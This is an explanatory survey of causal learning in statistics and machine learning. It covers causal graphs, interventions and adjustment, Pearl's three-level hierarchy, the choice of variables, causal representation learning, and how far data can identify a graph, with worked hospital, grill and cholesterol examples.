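# Causal learning in machine learning: building causal graphs, predicting in changed conditions, and measuring progress toward general intelligence

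## What a causal graph says and what it is used for

Causal learning is the part of statistics and machine learning concerned with finding out what influences what and using that knowledge to predict. It starts from the difference between predicting what will be observed and predicting the effect of an action. A shop's records may show that customers who buy toothpaste often buy floss as well, and a program can use that pattern to guess the contents of the next basket. But the shop can't tell from those records alone what will happen to sales if it doubles its prices, because earlier price rises happened under particular market conditions, and customers may react differently to one that the shop simply imposes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, uses both examples to distinguish seeing from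 doing, and adds that no amount of passive observation alone can show what an action will do.

Statisticians summarise observational data (data recorded without anyone setting the variables) in a joint distribution, which in the simplest case is a table of how often each combination of values occurs. An earlier survey by Pearl, *Causal inference in statistics* (2009), separates causal questions from statistical ones by whether the joint distribution is enough to answer them. Anyone who has the distribution can calculate correlations, regressions and conditional probabilities, but calculating an effect requires further assumptions. Even a complete table of symptoms and diseases is consistent both with diseases causing symptoms and with symptoms causing diseases, so a doctor cannot learn from the table alone whether relieving the symptom would cure the patient.

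### Arrows, parents and equations

A causal graph supplies the missing information. It is a diagram with one node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. In the usual case the arrows form no loops, and the diagram is then a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it; its descendants are the ones that can be reached from it by following arrows forward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has a gas grill as its example. The flame has two parents, the gas level and the igniter:

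gas level → flame ← igniter

The knob on the front also affects the flame, but only through the gas level, so the diagram has no arrow from the knob to the flame. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the diagram includes. If it omits the gas level, the knob becomes a parent of the flame.

Most of the assumptions in a causal graph come from the arrows the modeller leaves out. A missing arrow means that one variable has no direct influence on another, while an arrow means only that there may be an influence, whose strength has to be estimated from data.

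A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines the model by four components: background variables, whose causes lie outside the model; the variables of interest; a function for each variable of interest, which computes its value from its parents and some of the background variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables. For the grill, flame = gas level × igniter, where the igniter is 1 if someone presses it and 0 otherwise. In most systems, the background variables serve as noise terms that represent all the influences the modeller has omitted.

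In the equation y = βx + u, the equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, with x and u determining y. If x is the severity of a disease and y the severity of a symptom, the algebraically equivalent equation x = (y − u)/β would wrongly describe the disease as depending on the symptom. The arrow from x to y rules out that reading.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X from outside. The modeller represents it by replacing the equation for X with the constant x and leaving the other equations unchanged. This removes every arrow into X from the graph. For example, pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match sets the flame regardless of the gas and the igniter. The flame still affects how the meat cooks, but the gas level does not change.

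### Reading dependence off the graph

Two variables are independent if learning the value of one does not change the probabilities of the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if this holds once the third is known. We can expect different independence relations depending on how the arrows in the graph meet.

In the chain gas level → flame → meat, the flame is a mediator, which carries the influence of the gas level to the meat. The gas level is correlated with how done the meat is, but if we already know how high the flame is, knowing the gas level doesn't help us predict doneness any better. A common cause behaves the same way. If severe illness makes doctors more likely to prescribe a drug and makes recovery less likely (drug ← severity → recovery), then drug and recovery are correlated even if the drug has no effect. Severity is a confounder, and the correlation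 disappears among patients who are equally ill.

Conditioning on a collider, a variable with two arrows entering it, has the opposite effect and makes its two causes dependent. In gas level → flame ← igniter, the state of the igniter alone gives no information about the gas level. But if someone has pressed the igniter and there is no flame, the gas must be off. Pearl gives the example of two fair coins. If a witness reports that at least one shows tails, and the first shows heads, then the second must show tails.

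D-separation extends these patterns to graphs of any size. A path is any sequence of arrows that joins two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A set Z of variables blocks a path in either of two cases:

- the path runs through a non-collider that is in Z;
- the path runs through a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in Z.

A set Z d-separates X and Y if it blocks every path between them. If the model's noise terms are independent of each other, X and Y are then independent given Z in every distribution the model can produce. The flame d-separates the gas level from the meat. The empty set d-separates the gas level from the igniter, but a set that includes the flame does not, nor does one that includes the meat, since well-done meat is evidence of a flame. Observational data can contradict a graph mainly by violating these implied independences.

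Under the same proviso about noise, the joint distribution is a product with one factor for each variable given its parents:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | paᵢ)

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of Vᵢ. An intervention do(X = x) removes the factor for X and puts the value x wherever X appears in the rest:

P(all variables except X | do(X = x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ) over all Vᵢ other than X, with X = x

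Pearl calls this the truncated factorisation. If all the variables are recorded, the analyst can estimate every factor on the right-hand side from observational data, and so use the graph to predict the effect of an action. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) gives a more general version, in which the intervention replaces the old factor for X with a new distribution and need not fix X at a single value. If the new distribution is a coin toss, the formula describes a randomised trial.

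The step assumes that the remaining factors stay the same. Wang, Richardson and Robins warn in *Causal Inference* (2025) that this assumption can fail in real systems. Giving people a treatment may change how they behave or how they report the outcome, and then the old relation between treatment and outcome no longer applies.

### A treatment that looks harmful

Take a hospital where half the patients have a severe form of a disease (S = 1) and half a mild form (S = 0). Doctors treat (T = 1) 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Mild patients recover (R = 1) with probability 0.9 if treated and 0.8 if not. For severe patients the figures are 0.5 and 0.4. So the treatment adds ten percentage points in each group. The graph has three arrows, S → T, S → R and T → R, and severity is a confounder. Among 1,000 patients the expected numbers are these:

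| Group | Patients | Recoveries | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 400 | 200 | 0.50 |
| Severe, untreated | 100 | 40 | 0.40 |
| Mild, treated | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |
| Mild, untreated | 400 | 320 | 0.80 |
| All treated | 500 | 290 | 0.58 |
| All untreated | 500 | 360 | 0.72 |

An analyst with only the last two rows would conclude that the treatment does harm. To find out what would happen if the hospital treated everyone, start from the factorisation along the graph:

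P(s, t, r) = P(s) P(t | s) P(r | s, t)

The intervention do(T = t) removes the middle factor, which describes how doctors choose:

P(s, r | do(T = t)) = P(s) P(r | s, t)

Summing over the two values of severity gives the adjustment formula:

P(r | do(T = t)) = Σₛ P(r | s, t) P(s)

If the hospital treats everyone, the recovery rate is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70. If it treats no one, the rate is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60. The treatment helps overall, as any treatment must if it helps in both groups and does not change who is severe.

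The misleading comparison comes from a formula that looks almost the same:

P(r | t) = Σₛ P(r | s, t) P(s | t)

Only the weights in the sum have changed, not the recovery rates. Severe cases make up 80% of the treated, so the recovery rate in that group is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. They make up 20% of the untreated, whose recovery rate is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.72. The adjustment formula instead weights both groups by the distribution of severity in the whole population. According to Wang and colleagues, a work of 1844 already used this calculation, which epidemiologists called direct standardisation.

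The graph shows which variables to adjust for when estimating a treatment's effect. A set of variables satisfies Pearl's back-door criterion if none of them is a descendant of the treatment and together they block every path between treatment and outcome that has an arrow into the treatment. The treatment's parents always qualify if all of them have been measured, but other sets may too, and the set need not include the common cause itself. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a case in which some patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Resistance tends to cause hypertension, and doctors usually give a drug to patients with hypertension. The survival rate is 0.74 among patients on the drug and 0.32 among the others, but it would be 0.25 if everyone took the drug and 0.40 if no one did. Resistance is unmeasured, but hypertension lies on the only back-door path (drug ← hypertension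 ← resistance → survival), so adjusting for hypertension alone gives the correct figures.

Adjustment can also be a mistake. It would be if the numbers in the hospital table were the same but S recorded a complication that sets in after treatment and that the treatment makes more likely. The arrow would then run T → S, making S a mediator. T would have no parents, so no adjustment would be needed. The crude rates would be the true results, 0.58 if everyone is treated and 0.72 if no one is, which means the treatment would be harmful. The data can't distinguish this case from the earlier one, because each graph joins every pair of variables and so implies no independence that a test could refute. The two graphs belong to the same equivalence class, the set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences. Choosing between them requires knowing whether S came before T.

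### Three kinds of question

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels, and the hospital supplies an instance of each.

Association concerns what one observation indicates about another. For example, the probability that a patient recovers, given that the doctors chose to treat, is 0.58, which can be calculated from the records alone. Intervention concerns the result of an action. If the hospital treated everyone, 0.70 of patients would recover, but estimating this requires either a randomised trial or the graph together with the records.

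A counterfactual describes what would have happened to the same individual had something been different, given what did happen. Wang and colleagues use a borrowed example of a bet to show how much this can differ from the effect of an action. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin toss correctly, and you call heads and lose. Calling heads has the same expected winnings as calling tails, so the interventional effect of the choice is zero. But given that you called heads and lost, calling tails would have won you $10,000.

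Suppose a severe patient in the hospital went untreated and did not recover. Even the graph and a perfect trial are not enough to determine whether the patient would have recovered with treatment. Suppose that of every 100 severe patients, 40 recover with or without treatment, 10 recover only with it, and 50 do not recover in either case. Or suppose that 50 recover only with treatment, 40 only without it, and 10 in neither case. In both versions, 50 of 100 treated patients and 40 of 100 untreated patients recover, so both match the table and any trial that compares the two groups. But of the 60 in 100 who do not recover without treatment, treatment would have rescued 10 in the first version and 50 in the second. The probability that it would have rescued this patient could be anything from one sixth to five sixths. A full structural causal model determines this probability because its equation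 for recovery specifies how each patient responds to both options. In the drug model of Bareinboim and colleagues, for example, about 2% of the patients who died without the drug would have lived with it.

Pearl claims that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one, and Bareinboim and colleagues have since made this precise in their causal hierarchy theorem. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) sets out conditions under which physical operations can sample some counterfactual distributions. For instance, a hospital could record what each doctor decides, then let a coin toss override the decision, and so measure how patients whom the doctor would have left untreated do with treatment. Pearl's statement that no experiment can answer a retrospective counterfactual, since nobody can treat the same patient twice, is therefore a little too sweeping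 for counterfactuals in general. It still holds for the question about the patient who has already failed to recover, because answering that question requires both outcomes for one person.

### Where the formalism came from

The diagrams go back to the American geneticist Sewall Wright, who in 1921 combined linear equations with arrows in what he called path diagrams and worked out how to derive correlations from the strengths of the paths. The idea of representing an action by altering an equation came from economics. Trygve Haavelmo used it in 1943, and in 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold spoke of "wiping out" the equation for the variable being acted on. In 1986 the epidemiologist James Robins published the g-formula, which Pearl later called the truncated factorisation. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines found it independently, as did Pearl, and the books by these four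 made graphs standard in the field. Pearl says he saw how these ideas were connected when Spirtes showed a slide, at a 1991 congress in Uppsala, of a causal diagram changing when someone manipulates a variable.

Every calculation above started from a known graph. In practice the graph has to be found, and most research in causal learning is about how far data, outside knowledge and experiments can establish which arrows are there. Another question is whether finding the graph improves prediction. If a second hospital treats different patients by different rules, a forecast based on the causes of recovery might still work there when one based on correlations fails, or it might not. Further questions are whether a machine that adapts well to change must hold something like a causal graph, whether present AI systems do, and whether Pearl is right that human-level intelligence depends on it.

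## Choosing the variables when an outcome has many causes

Anyone looking for a causal graph must first choose which variables to use as nodes, and different choices give different graphs for the same system. Leaving the gas level out of the grill's diagram makes the knob a direct cause of the flame. Unlike omitting a common cause, this omission does no harm, because the shorter graph still correctly predicts what turning the knob will do.

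The frequency of storks is a reasonable predictor of human births in Europe (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, 2021). Suppose this is because larger countries have more of both. If the analyst includes land area as a variable, the graph is storks ← area → births, and the two counts are independent among countries of equal size. If the analyst leaves area out, a graph of the two correlated counts can only fit the data if it has an arrow between them. Whichever way the arrow points, the graph wrongly predicts that changing one count will change the other.

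A list of variables is causally sufficient if it includes every common direct cause of any two variables on it. When this condition fails, we can learn very little about effects from correlations. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, consider two variables X and Y that are linearly related with correlation r. For any number c, there is a model with a hidden common cause in which the correlation is r and raising X by one unit changes Y by c. The effect could be large, zero or opposite in sign to the correlation. Some algorithms allow for hidden common causes, but they leave more arrows undecided.

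The data do not determine which list of variables to use. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, describe the decision to learn a graph over particular variables as itself a substantive commitment. The philosopher Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, observes that many inference procedures give different causal results for the same system when researchers describe it with different variables. He defends criteria for preferring some descriptions to others.

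### Many causes, few records

Recording more variables helps protect against omitting a cause, but each additional parent makes the outcome harder to model. A binary outcome with k binary parents needs 2ᵏ conditional probabilities, one for each combination of parent values. With ten parents, there are 1,024 combinations. If these are equally common, 10,000 records provide about ten per combination. An estimate from ten records has a standard error of up to 0.16, so a true probability of 0.5 can easily be estimated as 0.3 or 0.7.

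Real causes are often rare, which makes the shortage worse. Suppose each of the ten causes is present in 10% of the records, independently of the others. Then about 3,500 of the 10,000 records have none of them. Any particular set of three occurs without the other seven in about five records, and any particular set of five will probably not occur at all.

Analysts usually reduce the number of values they must estimate by assuming that the causes act separately. A logistic regression with ten binary causes has only eleven, a baseline and one weight per cause. But it assumes that each cause shifts the log-odds of the outcome by a fixed amount, regardless of which other causes are present.

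Screening candidate causes one at a time can miss all the causes of an outcome. Suppose we toss two fair coins, A and B, and let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of them lands heads. Whichever way A lands, Y is 1 with probability ½, because B is equally likely to match A or differ from it. So Y is independent of A, and by the same argument it is independent of B, although the two together determine it. A researcher who tests each coin separately will discard both. Testing all pairs would find them, but 100 candidates form 4,950 pairs, and if the outcome depends in the same way on three coins, the researcher has to search 161,700 triples.

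The exact independence is a coincidence that depends on the coins being fair, and the usual assumption of faithfulness rules out such coincidences. In practice, near-independence is almost as troublesome. If B lands heads with probability 0.51, then Y has probability 0.49 when A lands heads and 0.51 when A lands tails. A researcher would need roughly 20,000 records to have a good chance of detecting that difference.

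Kugler and colleagues construct a case in which one variable determines whether the noise in another keeps or reverses its sign. The noise is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so reversing it doesn't change its distribution. The arrow is real, because changing the cause would change the outcome in each individual case, but it can't be detected from the joint distribution. A randomised experiment wouldn't detect it either, since the outcomes have the same distribution in both arms.

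When causes interact, it also makes less sense to ask how much each one contributes. Phenylketonuria is an inherited disorder in which the body cannot properly break down phenylalanine, an amino acid in most dietary protein. Children with the disorder usually suffer severe brain damage on an ordinary diet, but largely avoid it if they start a low-phenylalanine diet soon after birth. Children without the disorder can eat ordinary food safely. Either removing the genetic defect or changing the diet would prevent the damage in every case. Each cause therefore accounts for 100% of the cases, and the shares add up to 200%.

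Dividing up the variance does not help. Suppose, as a simplification, that damage = gene × diet, where each factor is 0 or 1 and 1 is the harmful value. In an imaginary population where 10% have the gene defect and 90% eat the ordinary diet, independently, the standard analysis of variance attributes 89% of the variation in damage to the gene alone, 1% to diet alone and 10% to the combination. If 90% have the defect and 10% eat the ordinary diet, the figures for gene and diet swap, though the biology is the same. Splitting the combined share equally would give one figure for each cause in each population, but the equal split is a convention and adds no information about the causes. The graph has the same two arrows in both populations, and would have them even if the effects added up or followed the exclusive-or rule, so only the equation for the outcome describes how its causes combine.

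The number of causes an outcome has depends partly on how we describe it. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) contrasts two accounts of a broken vase: kinetic energy became localised stress and cracks spread through a network of countless molecules, or the cat knocked the vase off the shelf. The paper argues that most everyday events have one or a few causes when people describe them in suitable variables. This is plausible for vases, which people have had centuries to learn to describe, but it helps less with a disease whose causes nobody yet knows how to describe.

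### Variables that someone can set in several ways

A coarser description can go too far and merge things with different effects. Writing do(X = x) assumes that the way someone sets X makes no difference to what follows. Spirtes and Scheines show with a hypothetical example that this fails for total cholesterol. LDL cholesterol promotes heart disease and HDL cholesterol protects against it, but the measured total combines them. In the example each is either low or high, and the total is medium when exactly one of them is high:

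| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of population | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.08 | 0.3 |

The risk in the whole population is 0.48. Bringing a patient's total to medium might lower the risk to 0.1 or raise it to 0.8, depending on whether HDL or LDL is high afterwards. The observed risk among people with a medium total is 0.61, which is an average of those two risks weighted by how common each kind of medium total is. A randomised trial would not reveal the problem. If the trial drug always produced high HDL and low LDL, the measured risk would be 0.1, and the results would not show that another drug that also brought the total to medium might lead to a risk of 0.8.

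Ambiguity depends on the outcome as well as the variable. Spirtes and Scheines change the numbers so that both kinds of medium total cholesterol carry a 0.3 risk of heart disease. Setting the total to medium then has a definite effect on heart disease, but its effect on a disease that depends only on HDL is still ambiguous.

Total cholesterol loses information because its two components can't be recovered from their sum. But variables can mislead even when they lose no information. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes considers two particles whose positions, P₁ and P₂, are independent and don't affect each other. He describes them with the mixtures C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂, from which both positions can be calculated. If each position has variance 1, C and D have a correlation of 0.8, yet neither causes the other. They have no hidden common cause either, because the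 positions don't cause C and D. The mixtures describe the same positions in a different way, so moving one particle changes both.

Spirtes argues that this is a practical worry in the social sciences and in brain imaging, where researchers cannot be sure whether a personality trait or a brain region is one thing or a blend of several. In physics, the particle positions seem the natural choice because someone can push one particle and leave the other alone. Researchers cannot run the same test on authoritarianism and intelligence because both belong to the same person.

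### Feedback and slow records

Mixing variables can also produce loops. In another of Spirtes's examples, A influences B but not the reverse. After the same change of variables, and once the system has settled, C and D depend on each other, so a graph without loops no longer describes the system.

Other loops are part of the system itself, as when predators reduce their prey and the shortage of prey then reduces the predators. The usual remedy is to give each variable a separate node for each time. Predators on Monday affect prey on Tuesday, which affect predators on Wednesday, so no path leads back to its starting node. Spirtes lists the restrictive conditions that must hold for the time labels to be dropped safely. One is that the causes change slowly enough for a late measurement to replace an early one, as a person's height at 45 can replace their height at 25.

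The remedy fails if the records are too far apart. Suppose two shops each set their price by looking at the other's price the day before. Measured as deviations from their usual levels, the prices follow

A(t) = 0.8 B(t−1) + noise, B(t) = 0.8 A(t−1) + noise,

with independent noise. Daily records reveal that each shop follows the other. But if an analyst has prices only for every second day, substituting one equation into the other gives

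A(t) = 0.64 A(t−2) + noise,

and likewise for B. In these records each price depends only on its own past, and the two series are completely independent. The analyst would draw no arrow between the shops, although forcing up one shop's price would raise the other's the next day. When the gap is much longer than the reaction time, cause and effect often fall within the same period, and the records no longer show which came first.

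### Learning the variables from raw data

A camera supplies millions of pixel values and no list of candidate causes. A pixel is a poor choice of node, since the same pixel may show a finger in one image and a cube in the next. Causal representation learning tries to find suitable variables and the graph that joins them from such data. Schölkopf and colleagues set out the programme in 2021, after noting that most work on causality takes the variables for granted. They write an observation X, such as an image, as

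X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ),

where the S's are hidden causal variables and the unknown function G, often called the mixing function, turns them into pixels. The learner tries to undo G. One clue is that an action should change few of the right variables. If a finger moves and a cube falls as a result, two positions change but a great many pixels do. Schölkopf and colleagues do not expect a single correct answer, since the appropriate level of detail depends on the task and on which interventions are possible.

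Earlier work on "disentanglement" tried to recover hidden factors from unlabelled images alone, in the simpler case where the factors are independent of one another. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible in general. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many invertible transformations make every new factor depend on every old one but leave the joint distribution unchanged.

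For example, suppose an object's position and size are independent standard normal variables, z₁ and z₂. The blends (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are then also independent and standard normal. A model built on the blends can generate exactly the same images as one built on position and size, so no number of images can distinguish the two models. The theorem still allows a method to succeed because its built-in assumptions happen to suit the data.

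Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six disentanglement methods on seven data sets. The random starting point and the tuning settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without the true labels. They also did not find that better disentanglement reduced the number of examples a later task needed.

Data from interventions can remove the ambiguity. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, give an example with two hidden variables and two measurements. In one model Z₂ influences Z₁:

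Z₁ = −Z₂ + e₁, X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂, X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂.

In the other, Z₁ and Z₂ are independent:

Z₁ = e₁, X₁ = −2Z₁ + 4Z₂, X₂ = 2Z₁ − 3Z₂.

Substituting for Z₁ gives X₁ = −2e₁ + 4Z₂ and X₂ = 2e₁ − 3Z₂ in both models. The models therefore agree on all observational data, and also on the data produced after someone changes the spread of Z₂. Distinguishing them requires an intervention on Z₁ that cuts its link to Z₂. Squires and colleagues prove that in linear systems, one such intervention on each hidden variable is enough, and that in the worst case, fewer single-variable interventions are not enough.

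Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, extended this to cases where the path from hidden variables to data is nonlinear, as it is with images. Their main theorem concerns data X = f(Z), where Z stands for d hidden variables, and makes four assumptions:

- f is differentiable and never maps two different values of Z to the same X (technically, it is an embedding);
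- the hidden variables follow a linear structural causal model without loops and with independent Gaussian noise;
- each intervention changes the equation of one hidden variable and removes its dependence on all its parents, though the variable may remain random;
- every hidden variable is the target of at least one intervention.

Suppose two models satisfy these assumptions and produce the same distribution of X without intervention and under each intervention. Then they have the same number of hidden variables and, after relabelling and rescaling those variables, the same causal graph, intervention targets and f. The model is therefore identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would determine everything except the hidden variables' names and units. The learner needs to know which data set involves no intervention, but not which variable each intervention targets.

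Much of this depends on the interventions cutting every arrow into the variables they target. If they only weaken or alter those arrows, the full graph and the hidden variables are no longer identifiable. Buchholz and colleagues can still recover which variables are ancestors of which, provided no intervention changes only the noise of a variable that has parents. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) lists results for other kinds of data, such as paired observations from before and after an intervention.

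Intervening on each variable separately takes a lot of work when there are hundreds of them. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, show that the number of interventions can grow with the logarithm of the number of variables if each intervention targets several at once. For every pair of hidden variables, some intervention must include the first and leave out the second, and another must do the reverse. Nine interventions can meet that condition for 100 variables. The learner does not need to know the targets, and Lee and colleagues also bound the error that remains with a finite amount of data, which most earlier work left open. However, their method needs a change in noise levels that affects each variable by a different ratio. It also requires the data to be a linear mixture of the hidden variables, and pixels are rarely a linear mixture of the properties of objects in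 an image.

### Tests of the learned variables

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on synthetic data that satisfy the methods' assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, instead used a physical device. Their light tunnel has a coloured lamp at one end, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and several sensors. They set five inputs, the red, green and blue brightness and the angles of the two filters, so they knew which variables a method should recover. An ordinary supervised model trained on labelled images could recover all five from new images, which showed that the images contained the necessary information.

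Gamella and colleagues tried three methods, each from a different family, and none consistently recovered the inputs. They gave the method of Buchholz and colleagues 60,000 images, with interventions that followed its assumptions. They then matched each learned variable with a true one and averaged the correlations, so a perfect score would be 1. The method scored 0.29 on the real images and 0.89 on images from a noise-free simulator of the same tunnel. The graph had only ten pairs of variables, but turning the learned graph into the true one took an average of 7.6 changes for the real images, compared with 2 for the simulated ones. Gamella and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the real images. Buchholz and colleagues had noted that their theory extends to independent noise added to the data, but in the tunnel the strength of the noise depends on the filter angles.

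The other two methods did about equally badly on real and simulated data, so noise cannot be the whole explanation. One of them compares different sets of measurements and extracts what they share. It recovered the lamp colours but missed the filter angles, even though one of the two sets it compared was a sensor reading of the angle. The other uses sequences in time and a record of which variable each intervention changed. The variables it learned were almost unrelated to their intended targets. Gamella and colleagues tried many settings and reproduced the original synthetic experiments to check for bugs, but they could not rule out a poor choice of network or too little data.

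These failures are a strong reason not to use the methods on harder problems, because the tunnel is far simpler than a street or a cell. They are weaker evidence against the theorems, which describe what unlimited data would determine and do not guarantee that a training procedure will find it. The experimenters also generated the causal relations among the inputs by computer, so the experiment tested only the step from causes to images. It did not test whether real hidden variables follow linear equations with Gaussian noise.

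High scores can also mislead. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the standard measures on artificial representations of known quality. When the true factors were strongly correlated, the correlation score that Gamella and colleagues used for the first method reached 0.97 even for representations that still mixed the factors. Representations missing nine of ten factors still got a perfect score on another popular measure. The tunnel inputs were also correlated, so the 0.89 on simulated images may somewhat overstate how well the method worked.

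Joshi and colleagues also question whether there is always one true list of variables to recover. In a simple circuit, an engineer can measure temperature, resistance, current and voltage. But temperature fixes the resistance, and resistance and current together fix the voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. A method that returns only temperature and current loses no information, but no standard score distinguishes this harmless omission from the loss of a factor that varies freely. The better description depends on what the engineer wants to do with it.

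Larger tests are becoming available, such as *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which contains about 200,000 images and 3 million video frames from realistic simulations of physics, robots and traffic, along with the true variables. Some researchers have also adopted less demanding goals. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes recovering blocks of variables, without separating the variables within each block, as a weaker but often more realistic goal. Lange and Kording would go further and give up guarantees of identifiability in favour of models good enough to act on.

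A more modest aim is to learn only the features that predict one outcome reliably across several environments, such as different hospitals. Even this requires some causal knowledge. A measurement may influence the outcome, result from it (as symptoms result from a disease), or share a hidden cause with it, and each arrangement calls for a different condition on the learned features. Behnam and Wang (2026) point out in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* that imposing the wrong condition makes a model discard useful information. While learning to predict, their method measures how badly the features violate each of the three conditions and shifts weight to the one it can satisfy without losing accuracy. It recovered the true arrangement on synthetic and partly synthetic data, but it chooses among only these three arrangements and can distinguish them only if the training environments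 differ in the right ways.

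## How much of the graph observational data can settle

Once the analyst has chosen the variables, the remaining task is to pick one of the graphs that could connect them. Two variables allow three loop-free graphs, since an arrow can point in either direction or be absent. Three variables form three pairs with the same three options each, which makes 27 graphs, but two of these are loops, leaving 25. There are 29,281 loop-free graphs on five variables and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ on ten. A computer that examined a billion graphs a second would need more than 130 years for the ten-variable ones.

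Programs therefore avoid going through the whole list. Many of them score graphs, rewarding a close fit to the data and penalising extra parameters, and look for the graph with the best score. According to Kugler and colleagues, methods guaranteed to find that graph take exponential time and are practical only up to about 30 variables. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that most score-based programs use local search instead. They change a few arrows at a time and may stop at a graph that scores better than its neighbours but does not have the best score overall.

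Chickering, Meek and Heckerman (2012) proved in *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard* that finding the best-scoring graph is NP-hard. Probably no fast method works in every case, since one would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found any. The problem is hard even when the learner has the exact joint distribution, along with an oracle that instantly answers any question about independence, and must find the graph with the fewest parameters that can represent the distribution. It remains hard if no variable may have more than three parents.

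This result concerns the worst case, and the hard cases in the proof involve hidden variables. If some graph on the recorded variables matches the independences exactly, and the analyst knows a limit on the number of parents, the number of independence tests needed grows only polynomially. Chickering and colleagues doubt that these conditions hold in most real applications.

### Different graphs, identical data

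Even a perfect search may not settle the graph. Let X and Y have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5, with Gaussian noise. A model with an arrow from X to Y produces such data:

X = e₁, Y = 0.5X + e₂,

where e₁ has variance 1 and e₂ has variance 0.75. So does a model with an arrow from Y to X:

Y = e₁, X = 0.5Y + e₂.

The two models have the same joint distribution, so a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the correlation but no information about the direction of the arrow. Among records where X happens to be 2, the mean of Y is 1 in either model. But if someone sets X to 2, the mean of Y moves to 1 if the arrow runs from X to Y and stays at 0 if it runs from Y to X.

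With three variables, independence tests can determine the direction of some edges. They can distinguish the collider A → B ← C from the chain A → B → C, but not that chain from the reversed chain A ← B ← C or the fork A ← B → C, since all three imply only that A and C are independent given B. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, each variable is binary and copies its parent with occasional errors. If 10% of copies are wrong, setting A to 1 in the chain A → B → C makes C equal to 1 with probability 0.82. In the reversed chain the probability stays at 0.5, although both chains produce the same observational data.

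In general, two graphs belong to the same equivalence class if they join the same pairs of variables and have the same unshielded colliders, which are colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them. The 25 graphs on three variables fall into 11 classes:

| Number of arrows | Graphs | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 25 | 11 |

With one arrow, each pair of variables gives a class of two graphs. With two arrows, each choice of middle variable gives two classes, one containing two chains and a fork and the other containing only the collider. The six graphs with three arrows imply no independence, so they form one class. The hospital graph of severity, treatment and recovery is one of these six.

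Some larger graphs are the only members of their classes. The grill graph is an example if we add the meat and assume some wind that makes the flame vary. Tests reveal the collider gas level → flame ← igniter. The arrow between flame and meat must then point to the meat, because the opposite direction would make the gas level and the meat independent, which they are not. At the other extreme, ten variables that are all joined to one another form a class of 3,628,800 graphs, one for each way of ordering them. Kugler and colleagues found that classes are often very small for the random graphs on which researchers usually test their programs, but a chain of 50 variables without colliders belongs to a class of 50.

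### The causal hierarchy theorem

The causal hierarchy theorem covers all causal questions, including those about hidden causes and counterfactuals. Bareinboim and colleagues consider every structural causal model over a fixed list of variables, treating two as the same if they agree on every counterfactual. Each distinct model then corresponds to a point in a region of finite-dimensional space. In some models, complete knowledge at one level of Pearl's hierarchy settles every question at the next. The theorem states that the set of these models has zero volume in the region.

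The levels "almost always" stay distinct in the sense that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception, much as a dart has probability zero of landing exactly on a particular line.

Observational data alone never determine the effects of interventions, because every causal model has a counterpart that produces the same observational data but different effects. If some variables are correlated, one hidden cause can produce every correlation in the counterpart, so that no recorded variable influences another. If no variables are correlated, the counterpart can contain an influence that does not show up in the data.

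An example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how this can happen. Patients fall into four equally large groups:

| Treated | Recovered | Would recover if treated |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | No | Yes |

Half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated, so treatment and recovery look like two independent coin tosses. But treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%, because the patients in the last row currently go untreated and would benefit from treatment.

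In exceptional cases, experiments can answer counterfactual questions. For example, if Y always equals X, an experiment shows how each individual would respond to a change in X, because nothing else affects Y.

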